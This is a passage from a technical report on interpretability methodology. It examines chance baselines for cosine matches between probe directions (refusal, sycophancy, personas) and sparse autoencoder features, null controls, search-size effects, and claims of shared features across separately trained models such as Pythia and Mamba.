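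The crowding results can't fill this gap, because a crowded feature isn't necessarily a hub. A hundred features in a tight group can all be crowded while each is the best match of exactly one feature in the other run. Every feature's k-occurrence can be counted from the same table of cosines that assigns the stability labels, so a study like this one could report k-occurrence alongside the labels with almost no extra computation. It could then check whether features with unusually high k-occurrence also have matches that fire on different tokens.

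## Finding the dictionary feature nearest to a probe

A researcher who has a direction for refusal, truth or sycophancy often identifies the corresponding dictionary feature by picking the one with the highest cosine. This is a max-cosine match with a single query, so the conclusion depends on one cosine, which is often low. Matches between seeds in the crowding study averaged 0.75 to 0.80, whereas several published matches between probes and features lie between 0.15 and 0.25. At cosines that low, whether a match is meaningful depends on the choice of baseline. Numbers without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

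### A cosine of 0.15

Suppose the probe comes from a model with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, and the dictionary has 16,384 features. The nearest feature has a cosine of 0.15. How impressive this is depends on the effective dimension:

| Effective dimension | Chance floor | Features expected above 0.15 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.08 | 0.000000004 |
| 1,200 | 0.11 | 0.0014 |
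| 200 | 0.28 | 275 |

The match is decisive if the directions are spread evenly across the full space. But if they effectively spread over only 200 dimensions, chance alone would produce a match this high, and a best match of only 0.15 would be lower than expected.

The middle row is the earlier estimate for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) confirms that such dictionaries are uneven. At layer 12 of this model, features lie much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would, and in some dictionaries 10 to 100 features have a neighbour above 0.97. But an average over the dictionary doesn't settle the matter for one probe, which may point into a crowded part of the space or an empty one. The probe's own cosines give a better estimate:

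$$d_{\text{probe}} = \left(\frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\cos(a,b_j)^2\right)^{-1}$$

For evenly spread directions this is about 2,304. If the root mean square cosine is 0.07, it is about 200, and the last row of the table applies. One real match among 16,384 features barely changes the estimate. A few dozen features clustered around the probe also hardly affect the average, so the estimate can miss them.

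Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They trained a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models, on Qwen2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Among its 17,920 features, the highest cosine was 0.171 with a "toxic" persona direction and 0.175 with a "refusal" persona direction. They interpret these values as alignment with known personas but don't report the highest cosine expected by chance. That would be 0.07 if the directions are evenly spread across all 3,584 dimensions, and 0.17 if the effective dimension is about 540.

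The identity of the nearest feature is better evidence than its cosine. The same feature had the highest cosine to both personas, and Kassem and colleagues had already singled it out by a different criterion, the relative size of its decoder vectors in the two models. A feature chosen at random would have a 1 in 17,920 chance of being the one they singled out. This agreement doesn't show that the feature represents either persona, because a feature that captures whatever fine-tuning changed might be nearest to many directions taken from the same model.

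Papers sometimes report a chance level for the wrong comparison. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions about events after its training data ends. One SAE feature, number 2191, has cosines of 0.16 and 0.25 with two versions of the refusal probe. The paper puts chance at about 0.02, which is the typical cosine for a single random pair in 2,048 dimensions. But this feature was picked from a dictionary of 32,768 partly because it was close to the probe, so a fairer comparison is 0.09, the chance level for the closest feature in the dictionary. The cosine of 0.16 is then less than twice the chance level instead of eight times.

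### Which directions to compare with

Uniform random directions are the easiest baseline to generate but usually the weakest. This weakness affected early research on *sensitive directions*, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its activations move along a given direction. In GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the predictions much more than moving the same distance in a uniform random direction. Much of what looked like a serious flaw in SAEs came from this choice of baseline. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with two better baselines. One was the difference between two random vectors drawn with the activations' mean and covariance, and the other was the difference between two real activations. Moving the same distance in either of these directions generally changed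 the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, although results varied by layer.

To test a match, a researcher could draw several hundred random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, find the feature nearest to each, and compare their scores with the probe's. Unlike the uniform baseline, this accounts for the probe and features lying in a shared low-dimensional region, but it doesn't account for activations being built from features.

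An equal mixture of 44 nearly perpendicular dictionary features has a cosine of about 0.15 with each of them, by the same $1/\sqrt m$ rule as in feature splitting. An SAE with 50 active features per token describes every activation as a mixture of 50 features. The difference between two arbitrary activations then contains up to 100 features, and some of them will probably have cosines of 0.1 or more with it. A probe built from activations would therefore pass the uniform baseline even if its labels were meaningless.

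To test that possibility directly, the researcher can use *shuffled labels*, assigning the labels at random and repeating the whole procedure for building the probe. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, then looked for a direction that carried this cue when the model explained its choice. In one model, the direction recovered the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and in all three seeds, changing activations along it had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction matched to the activations' covariance. The result passed that covariance baseline, but a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

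Shuffled labels can also be too strict. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, built an anti-sycophancy direction for Qwen3-14B by averaging the differences between 128 pairs of activations. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds, adjusting every direction's strength so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally:

| Comparison directions | Standard deviation of cosine to the real direction | Cosine of 0.5 or more | Larger effect than the real direction |
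|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main activation axes | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Signs of the pair differences randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

The randomised directions still pointed largely along the real one or its opposite, and all four that had a larger effect had cosines above 0.80 to it. Randomising the signs shrinks what the pairs have in common and what differs between them by similar factors, so scaling the result back to full length restores both. Using more pairs doesn't help. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines between the comparison directions and the real one. The cosine between Eftekharizadeh's scrambled direction and the real cue direction would also help to interpret the 61% to 76%, since the scrambled direction may have kept part of the real one.

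The middle row of the table also matters for choosing the effective dimension. A direction entirely within the span of the eight axes would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt 8$, or 0.354. The measured value is 0.338, so the real direction's projection onto those axes has about 95% of its full length, even though the space has roughly 5,000 dimensions. A probe direction can therefore lie mostly within a tiny part of the space, and the floor depends on how many features are concentrated there.

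A study of several concepts can, with little extra work, use probes for unrelated concepts as a further baseline, built in the same way from the same number of examples. In Bal's test of GPT-2 small, eight unrelated probes shared a matching feature, with absolute cosines of 0.30 to 0.70, while the floor for evenly spread directions was about 0.15. A match can therefore be several times above that floor without being specific to the concept, because other concepts match the same feature just as well. Naming a feature after a probe implies that the match is specific, and this baseline tests that more directly than the others do.

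### Searching until something matches

Researchers usually try several probes or search several dictionaries. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. If every combination exists, that makes 336 dictionaries with almost 14 million features in total. The next table gives the floor for the best match in searches of this size, assuming the candidates are independent. Dictionaries for neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the floor would actually rise less as the search grows.

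| Search | Floor, effective dimension 2,048 | Floor, effective dimension 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary of 16,384 features | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| All 14 million features | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| The same, with 20 versions of each probe | 0.13 | 0.40 |

A wide search multiplies the number of candidates by more than 16,000 but raises the floor by less than half. The larger danger is that layers differ in how evenly their directions are spread. If 27 layers have an effective dimension of 1,200 and one has 200, their floors are 0.11 and 0.28. The best match will then almost always come from the uneven layer, even if the dictionaries contain nothing related to the probe, and the researcher might report that the model represents refusal in that layer.

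A baseline that searches fewer directions than the researcher did can also make random features look meaningful. If a researcher compares the best of 16,384 random features with the best of 500 random directions, the feature will be closer to the probe 97% of the time, because features make up 97% of the 16,884 directions. In 2,304 dimensions, the best cosines would average 0.083 and 0.063, an apparent advantage of about 30% that disappears when the baseline also has 16,384 directions. Searching many features distorts significance tests even more than cosines, since a 5% threshold applied to 16,384 features lets about 820 through by chance.

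The remedy is to run the complete search on each null probe, through the same layers, dictionaries and token positions, and compare the real probe's best hit with the best hits from the null probes. This requires enough null probes to reach the chosen significance level. With 100 null directions per family, the smallest p-value Luo and colleagues could get after correcting for three families was about 3%, above their 1% threshold, so they raised the number to 320. Another safeguard is to fix the choices beforehand. Eftekharizadeh chose layers on one part of the data, without looking at whether interventions worked there, and analysed the test part once.

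*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) handles the many candidates differently, using *knockoffs*. These are artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations with one another but have no link to the label beyond what the real features explain. A feature counts as a discovery if it beats its copy by a large enough margin. The method keeps the share of false discoveries below 10% on average over repeated studies. The share in one study can be higher, so the method doesn't guarantee the paper's statement that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false. The test uses the features' activity on labelled data, so it complements a cosine match but can't replace the floor.

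Shortlisting features by their closeness to a probe can also introduce a selection effect. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the ten features in each layer that are closest to a refusal direction, and the refusal features it ends up with have an average cosine of 0.23 to that direction. Some of that closeness comes from the shortlisting. The paper's finding that refusal features are closer to the direction than features for harmful content are is more informative than the 0.23 average.

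### Why a correct probe may have no close feature

A probe direction is an estimate, and with few examples most of it is noise. Suppose the two classes really differ along one direction by δ standard deviations and the noise is equal in all *d* dimensions. With *n* examples per class, the cosine between the estimated difference of means and the true direction is about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}}$$

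For δ = 3 and 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives 0.12 with 8 examples per class, 0.40 with 100 and 0.81 with 1,000. Bal used 8 positive and 8 negative prompts per concept in a model with 768 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.21. We would therefore expect few probes to have a feature at 0.5 or above, and only 7 of the 83 did. Real noise is concentrated on a few axes, which could also push unrelated probes towards the same feature. Bal saw more shared features when the prompts followed a common template, as we would expect if this were happening.

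In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such noise by keeping only the SAE features whose activity differed most between the classes. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate of a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy from 16% to between 20% and 26%, depending on how many features they kept. For refusal, the rate fell from 34% to between 26% and 32%, and a linear probe for AI coordination got much worse. The evidence for denoising is weak, because the sampling error with 50 test prompts per concept is about six percentage points and the paper's summary reports the best of four settings. They also kept at least 1,000 features in each setting, far more than one feature per concept.

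More data doesn't remove *correlated concepts* from the estimated direction. If refusals mostly follow questions about recent events, the difference of means also contains a direction for recent events. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that the difference of means picked up the topic and recency of the questions, while the linear probe concentrated on the wording of the refusal. Directions estimated from the same data by different methods had cosines of only 0.33 to 0.59 with one another.

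Even a perfect linear classifier for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature's decoder vector, because the classifier detects the feature, while the decoder vector represents what the feature adds to the activations. Suppose one feature adds (1, 0) and another, often active at the same time, adds (0.6, 0.8). A classifier for the first feature must not respond to the second, so it uses the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with the first feature's decoder direction is 0.8, and the cosine can be much lower when many features overlap. The encoder also detects features, so it makes sense to compare a classifier with the encoder vectors too, and to reserve decoder matching for differences of means.

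A concept may be spread over several features. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trained small SAEs on steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. An SAE with 16 features, 9 to 14 of them active, reconstructed difference-of-means vectors with an average cosine of 0.96 to the originals. If the active features contributed equally and were perpendicular, none of them would have a cosine above about 0.32 to the whole vector. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) likewise decomposes refusal directions to separate the features that several kinds of refusal share from those specific to one kind.

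Some concepts can be represented with fewer features than others. The 2024 post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* rebuilt a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini from two features, and removing the rebuilt direction suppressed refusals at least as well as removing the original, though the post cautions that this result may not be robust. For sycophancy, three features gave a weaker version of the effect in Phi-3, and no sparse combination worked in the Gemma models. Feature splitting would also spread a concept across several features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, a few features close to the sentiment probe ranked low when other methods selected features for steering, which the paper attributes to splitting. Naming only the feature nearest to the probe would also omit these features.

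For such concepts, a more useful report would state how well the best one, two, five and ten features together reconstruct the probe, and give the same figures for null probes. Using more features improves the reconstruction of any direction, so these figures need a baseline just as the single cosine does.

### Testing whether the match does anything

Bal's toy model compresses 32 known true features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good autoencoder and a deliberately degraded one, each with 128 features, and matched every true feature to the dictionary feature with the highest absolute cosine. Bal then removed the matched features one at a time. In the degraded autoencoder, removing 17 of the 22 had no effect because they never fired when the target was present. In the good autoencoder, removing 2 of the 22 had no effect.

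The figure of 17 in 22, or 77%, is less alarming than it looks. The paper's abstract says it covers features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but according to the detailed account, only one of the 17 had passed. High cosines are also common by chance in the toy model. With 128 random directions in 8 dimensions, the best absolute cosine averages 0.83, and about 11% of true features would have a match above 0.90. The degraded autoencoder's measured rate was also 11%, so by this criterion its matches were no better than random, and there was little reason to expect the matched features to fire.

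Bal later retrained both autoencoders with a fully reproducible procedure. In the degraded autoencoder, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold, and 3 of those 18 matches never fired. In the good one, all 22 passed and 2 never fired. All five matches that never fired were pairs of opposite directions, like the 0.9997 example in the first section, and a signed cosine would have rejected them. Pushing activations along these features' decoder directions with the sign reversed still changed the intended target 143 to 310 times as much as it changed other features. Their directions can therefore be used for steering, even though a monitor that relied on the features firing would miss the concept.

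The audit therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline, namely that absolute cosines can pair a concept with a feature that never fires for it, even in a good dictionary. The audit used two small autoencoders, with one seed each in the rerun, and Bal warns against applying the rates to real models. In GPT-2 small, one of the seven matches above 0.5 never fired, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. Removing a matched feature typically changed its own concept's words only 1.6 times as much as those of other concepts, compared with 134 times in the good toy autoencoder.

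A low cosine is an equally unreliable reason to dismiss a feature. Droste and colleagues studied how features in one layer of Pythia-160M affect features in the next. They found 38,125 strong effects by intervention, and in 88% of them both contributing features had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with the affected feature. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the share was 54%. High cosines were still informative. Among candidate links where the feature added by the layer had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its target, 70% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. These are links between layers, not matches to probes, but they show that a cosine threshold can exclude most real pairs even when most pairs above it are real.

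Feature 2191 in Qwen3-1.7B can make the model produce refusal openings, even though it has a low cosine with the full-data probe (the two are 81 degrees apart). On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding the feature's decoder direction once made every response begin with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of". The probe direction did the same at about twice the strength. Three random directions and a shuffled-label probe had no such effect at moderate strengths. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even perpendicular directions have the same effect if the rest of the network maps them to the same output.

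The feature also controls something narrower than refusal. Only about a third of the responses with a forced opening ended as real refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Another feature in the same dictionary, associated with apologies, was active in 97% of refusals. It ranked among the 20 most relevant by each of the paper's three criteria, including closeness to the probe, but adding its direction never produced an apology.

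## Matching features between independently trained models

Separately trained models have no common axes, so a decoder cosine between them is hard to interpret. Yet one study found decoder cosines above 0.9 between such models, higher than most studies find between two autoencoders trained on the same model. This is most likely because its autoencoders all started from the same random directions. Matching features by their activity on shared text doesn't require common axes and gives better evidence that models have features in common, but picking the best of many candidates inflates those scores too.

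### Why separate models have no common axes

The layers of a transformer read from and add to one running vector per token, the *residual stream*. Suppose we rotate this space, replacing every vector *x* by *Rx*, where *R* is an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles). We also multiply every weight matrix that writes to the stream by *R*, and every matrix that reads from it by the transpose of *R*. Each layer then receives exactly what it received before:

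$$(W_{\text{read}}R^\top)(Rx) = W_{\text{read}}\,x$$

Rotating the axes of a model's activation space and adjusting the weights to match leaves its predictions the same, apart from some complications with normalisation steps. A model's predictions therefore don't determine its axes, and there is no reason to expect two runs that start from different random weights to end up with the same ones.

A feature with decoder direction $d_i$ in one model has direction $Rd_i$ in the rotated copy. After a random rotation, its true counterpart scores no better on average than any other feature.

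Equal width lets us compute a cosine but doesn't solve this problem. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares features of two text-generating models, MDLM and SEDD, by their raw decoder cosines. It calls the comparison valid because both models have 768 dimensions and the GPT-2 architecture, and because the SAEs come from corresponding layers. None of this gives the models common axes. A low cosine therefore wouldn't show whether the models share features, though a high one would still need an explanation.

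When the widths differ, the same paper multiplies each decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This cancels any rotation, and the scores can be compared across models because they refer to the same 42,000 or so tokens. These lists of scores need their own chance floor, though, because unrelated features will look alike if most features raise the scores of the same common tokens.

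### One model's autoencoder on another model's activations

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine 512-dimensional Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. McCann trained a separate SAE for each model at seven places in the residual stream and compared the decoders directly. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with cosine above 0.5. The post *Features of SAEs are universal*, which gives mean max cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, is based on this paper.

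McCann then ran the first model's SAE on the other models' activations and measured the explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\bar x$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. A reconstruction that varies as much as the activations but is unrelated to them scores about −1. The average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across locations in the network and were negative everywhere from layer 2 onward.

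To correct for a rotation, McCann used the Procrustes method from word translation, with tokens in place of known word pairs. Each token gives one activation vector in each model, and the method finds the orthogonal matrix *R* that brings model *N*'s centred activations closest to the first model's.

After this rotation, the first model's SAE reconstructed the other models' activations with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99. McCann concludes that the models have the same features in rotated spaces.

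The recovery is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears, because it doesn't depend on what model *N*'s own SAE learned. The rotation moves model *N*'s activations close to those of the first model, and the first model's SAE then reconstructs them.

Reconstruction is also an easy test to pass. In a two-layer, 64-dimensional model that McCann trained on bracket matching, the SAEs reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as the activations. The rotated activations of other models scored only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990. McCann doesn't report a noise baseline for Pythia.

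Part of the original failure may also come from a difference in the models' average activations, which is a simpler cause than rotation. An SAE adds a fixed offset to every reconstruction, and this offset suits its own model's average activation but not another model's. The Procrustes fit uses centred activations, so the correction may have removed this mismatch as well as the rotation. Correcting only the average would show how much the rotation contributes.

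McCann's comparison of feature activity is more informative. McCann ran the first model's SAE on both models' activations and correlated each feature's activity in one with the same feature's activity in the other. This method doesn't select the best match from many candidates, so unrelated activations should give correlations near zero. Before rotation, the average correlation on Pythia was 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer. After rotation, it rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15% to 51% of features exceeded 0.5. The models' activations have a lot in common after rotation, but many individual features still behave differently.

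### Is the rotation random?

McCann also argues that *R* is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. The first piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99. For a random rotation, the expected value is about $\sqrt{2 \times 512}$, or 32. This distance is easier to interpret as an average cosine between a direction and its rotated version:

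$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}R}{d} = 1 - \frac{\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2}{2d}$$

For Pythia, this gives 0.0006, which matches the average that McCann reports separately from the eigenvalues of *R*, so the two results express the same fact.

The other evidence is that the eigenvalues of *R* are spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation. But a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along also has evenly spread eigenvalues, and its distance from the identity is exactly 32, so it would pass both tests without being random. McCann rules out this case by showing that *R* is far from every reordering of the axes. The tests show that the models' axes are unrelated on average, which is all that matters for decoder cosines, but they don't establish that *R* is uniformly random.

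Axes can drift even within one training run. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia model at layer 3 and got a distance of 16.81, which means that directions kept an average cosine of 0.72. The final model's SAE scored 0.907 on that model's own activations. Transfer between the two checkpoints scored −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after it. McCann stresses that this is a single pair of checkpoints, but the result suggests that transfer without rotation can be unreliable after long training, even between checkpoints of the same model.

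Steering directions also fail to transfer between models. McCann built directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia model, then added them to the others without rotating them. They changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann describes this as inverted transfer, but the effect was measured with KL divergence, which gives only the size of a change, not its direction. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another model and predicts that this will improve results, but lists the prediction as untested.

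### The cosines contradict the rotation

McCann explains the puzzle by proposing that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated space. But a decoder has to write into the same space that its encoder reads from, so if model *N*'s activations are a rotated version of the first model's, the directions needed to reconstruct them are rotated too. Decoder cosines should then be near the chance floor, which is 0.16 for 4,096 features (McCann's smaller dictionary size) and 0.17 for 16,384, and almost no feature should have a match above 0.5.

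Crowded or low-dimensional dictionaries can't close the gap, because a random rotation also separates any dense regions they share, as in the crowding study.

The toy model has a milder form of the same conflict. For five seeds that shared fixed input and output weights, the fitted rotations imply that directions kept an average cosine of 0.11 to 0.31. But the mean max cosine was 0.89, well above the floor of about 0.37 for 512 features in 64 dimensions.

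A high decoder cosine between rotated models is possible if the directions in each dictionary depend little on the model it describes. That would happen if every SAE began from the same random directions and stayed close to them. The two accounts make opposite predictions about one measurement that McCann doesn't report:

| | Same features, rotated spaces | Shared start, little movement | McCann's result |
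|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine before rotation | about 0.16 | high | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Decoder cosine after rotating one dictionary | high | about 0.16 | not reported |
| Reconstruction before rotation | poor | poor | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Reconstruction after rotation | good | good | 0.85 to 0.99 |

Both accounts predict the reconstruction results, because rotating the activations helps the first model's SAE regardless of where its directions came from. Only a shared starting point fits the cosine similarities between the decoders before rotation. Rotating one decoder and repeating the comparison would take a few seconds and would probably settle the question.

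### Could a shared start produce 0.92?

The paper doesn't give the random seed or the starting directions of its SAEs. If two decoder directions started out identical and drifted in unrelated ways, a cosine of 0.92 between them would mean that each had turned only about 16 degrees, keeping a cosine of about 0.96 with the starting direction.

Such small movement is plausible because the SAEs had so little data. McCann trained and evaluated them on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens, and doesn't report how many passes training made over them. The pruning study that found match rates of 1% to 4% between seeds used 1.5 million tokens, which was already considered a short training run.

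The 0.92 is also hard to explain without a shared initialization because the SAEs were trained so briefly. Liu found that even on a single model, decoders with independent initializations become alike only long after reconstruction has converged. In the crowding study, such decoders averaged 0.75 to 0.80 after a billion tokens, so it would be remarkable for SAEs on different models to reach 0.92 with a tiny fraction of that data.

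However, McCann used the older activity penalty, and earlier work found autoencoders trained with it quite stable across seeds, according to a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia. Stability within one model still wouldn't explain agreement between models whose axes are unrelated.

At the last layer, the share of features with a match above 0.5 fell to 62%. McCann attributes this to the unembedding matrices, which differ between the models. But the rotation account predicts a share near zero at every layer, so it doesn't explain the 99% share at the other layers. A shared start could produce different shares if training moved some dictionaries further than others, though McCann doesn't measure this.

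A shared start is therefore the best available explanation, but it is still an inference, because a coding error or an unreported processing step could also have made the decoders alike. McCann released the code and invited scrutiny, especially of the claim that the rotations are random. At the end of May 2026 the post had no comments, and no published reply seems to address the conflict.

McCann says it would count against the rotation account if reconstruction failed to improve after rotation in a pair of much larger models. This would be a weak test, because the Procrustes method can leave the activations unrotated. The rotation it fits can therefore never move them further from the target, and some improvement is likely for almost any pair.

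### How well a nearly random dictionary performs

Poor performance might reveal that an SAE's directions had barely moved during training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well such SAEs perform. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens, and kept parts of them at or near random values. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions, so only the encoder and offsets can learn. A *soft-frozen decoder* can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. They also tried stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95.

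The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12, with about 160 features active per token. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The last column is the lowest average cosine that two such dictionaries would have if they started at the same point and drifted in unrelated directions.

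| Decoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing | Cosine from a shared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | no fixed minimum |
| Within 0.80 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Within 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Within 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Frozen | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is closest to McCann's case. Two such dictionaries, trained on unrelated models from the same initialization, would match at about 0.90, yet each would explain 69% of the variance in its own model and do nearly as well as a fully trained SAE at causal editing. A language model's descriptions of the features also predicted when they would fire almost equally well, with an accuracy of 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder at 0.80 and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

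Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" full training, which is a little strong. In their statistical tests, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But the differences in probing and causal editing are small enough that a good score on either can't show that a decoder has moved far from its starting point.

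The soft-frozen decoder at 0.80 also has more freedom to learn than the paper suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a real feature has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.80 with any random starting direction. But a direction can turn 37 degrees towards a real feature and still satisfy the limit. If it started at the chance floor of 0.09, it could reach a cosine of about 0.67 with that feature. At a limit of 0.95 it could reach only about 0.40, so the stricter version better tests what an almost random dictionary can do.

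The decoder directions in their fully trained SAEs also changed slowly at first. After 5% of training, or 25 million tokens, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, but most of its decoder directions had hardly changed. After 10%, their cosine similarities with their initial directions were still concentrated near 0.8. McCann's SAEs were trained on about 1/400 as many different tokens as this SAE had been at the 5% mark.

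It wouldn't be unusual if the SAEs in McCann's study shared a start. Korznikov and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same starting directions and data order to make the comparison fair. Researchers comparing decoders across models can rule out the influence of a shared start by using a different seed for each SAE and reporting how far each decoder moved from its starting directions.

### Matching features by when they fire

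The alternative, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, is to pair the features whose activity on the same text correlates most. Rotating a model's space doesn't change when its features fire, and the models can have different widths. If the models divide the text into different tokens, researchers have to align the tokens first.

The correlation of the best match is still a maximum over thousands of candidates, so it has its own chance floor. This floor depends on how often features fire and how much text the researchers use. Suppose two features simply switch on or off. One fires on *m* tokens, the other on *n*, and they overlap on *k*. If both are rare, their correlation is about

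$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

If a feature fires on three tokens in a sample of 30,000, and 32 features of the other dictionary are active on each token, up to 96 candidates overlap with it. Any candidate that fires only once in the sample has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with the feature from a single coincidence. If both features have to fire at least ten times, a correlation that high needs about six shared tokens, which is far less likely by chance.

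Several features can still have the same best match. Suppose two features each fire at strength 1 on 100 tokens, with no overlap, and both fire at strength 20 on one end-of-text marker. Their correlation is 400/500, or 0.80, because the single large value dominates. All features that respond strongly to that marker would correlate with one another, and many could share a best match. These hubs come from a few extreme tokens rather than the geometry of directions, but they affect the matching in the same way.

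### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality*, by Wang and colleagues, accounted for the chance floor from the start. It compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a model of similar size that passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention heads. Both models were trained on the same text dataset and use the same tokens.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models. They ran the models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, took the highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba. This is a maximum over 589,824 candidates. For a null baseline, they replaced the Mamba SAE with a random one of the same size and kept only its most active features, so that it was equally sparse. They also made two comparisons in which fewer things differed:

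| Pythia features compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random SAE | below 0.196 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia, with SAEs from another seed | 0.806 |

The steps in this table are more useful than the final average of 0.681 alone. Training the SAEs again on the same model already lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by only 0.044 more. Most of the disagreement between Pythia and Mamba therefore seems to come from the SAEs, not from differences between the models.

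Individual features show the same pattern. For more than 60% of them, the best correlation with Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation with the other Pythia. Matches also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The search covered all layers, and there is no reason to expect a random SAE to produce this order.

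The random baseline doesn't show what kind of features match. A feature that fires on one particular word is easy for any language model to learn and easy to match, and random directions rarely fire that way. Wang and colleagues noticed that a higher correlation didn't always mean that two features were closer in meaning, because a feature's complexity also affects its correlation. They therefore prefer to measure how much each feature's correlation drops when the architecture changes, which removes some of the effect of complexity.

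Comparing these scores directly with McCann's correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 would be misleading. Wang and colleagues chose each feature's best partner from all layers of the other Pythia model, which raises the score. McCann followed one fixed feature through a single fitted rotation, and any error in that rotation lowers the correlation. The two results are compatible, and the real agreement between separately trained models could lie anywhere between them.

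### Do matched features have the same arrangement?

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of evidence. It pairs features by their highest activity correlation, then tests whether the paired decoder directions are arranged similarly in the two models. For example, if two features are close together in one model, their partners should be close together in the other. McCann lists this paper among those that rely on decoder cosines, but it doesn't compare decoder directions that way.

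The main measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of decoder directions to its main axes and finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the sets. A second measure, RSA, correlates the distances between features in one model with the distances between their matches in the other. Neither measure depends on how the two spaces are rotated.

The pairing needed a lot of filtering. Lan and colleagues removed features that responded mostly to padding, punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, which had greatly lowered the scores. They also required partners to have a top token in common and removed pairs in which several features shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, but only 7% did in a comparison of two Llama models. Losing this many pairs doesn't prove that there are hubs, because if each feature in one dictionary were paired with a random feature in another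 of the same size, only 37% would have a partner to themselves.

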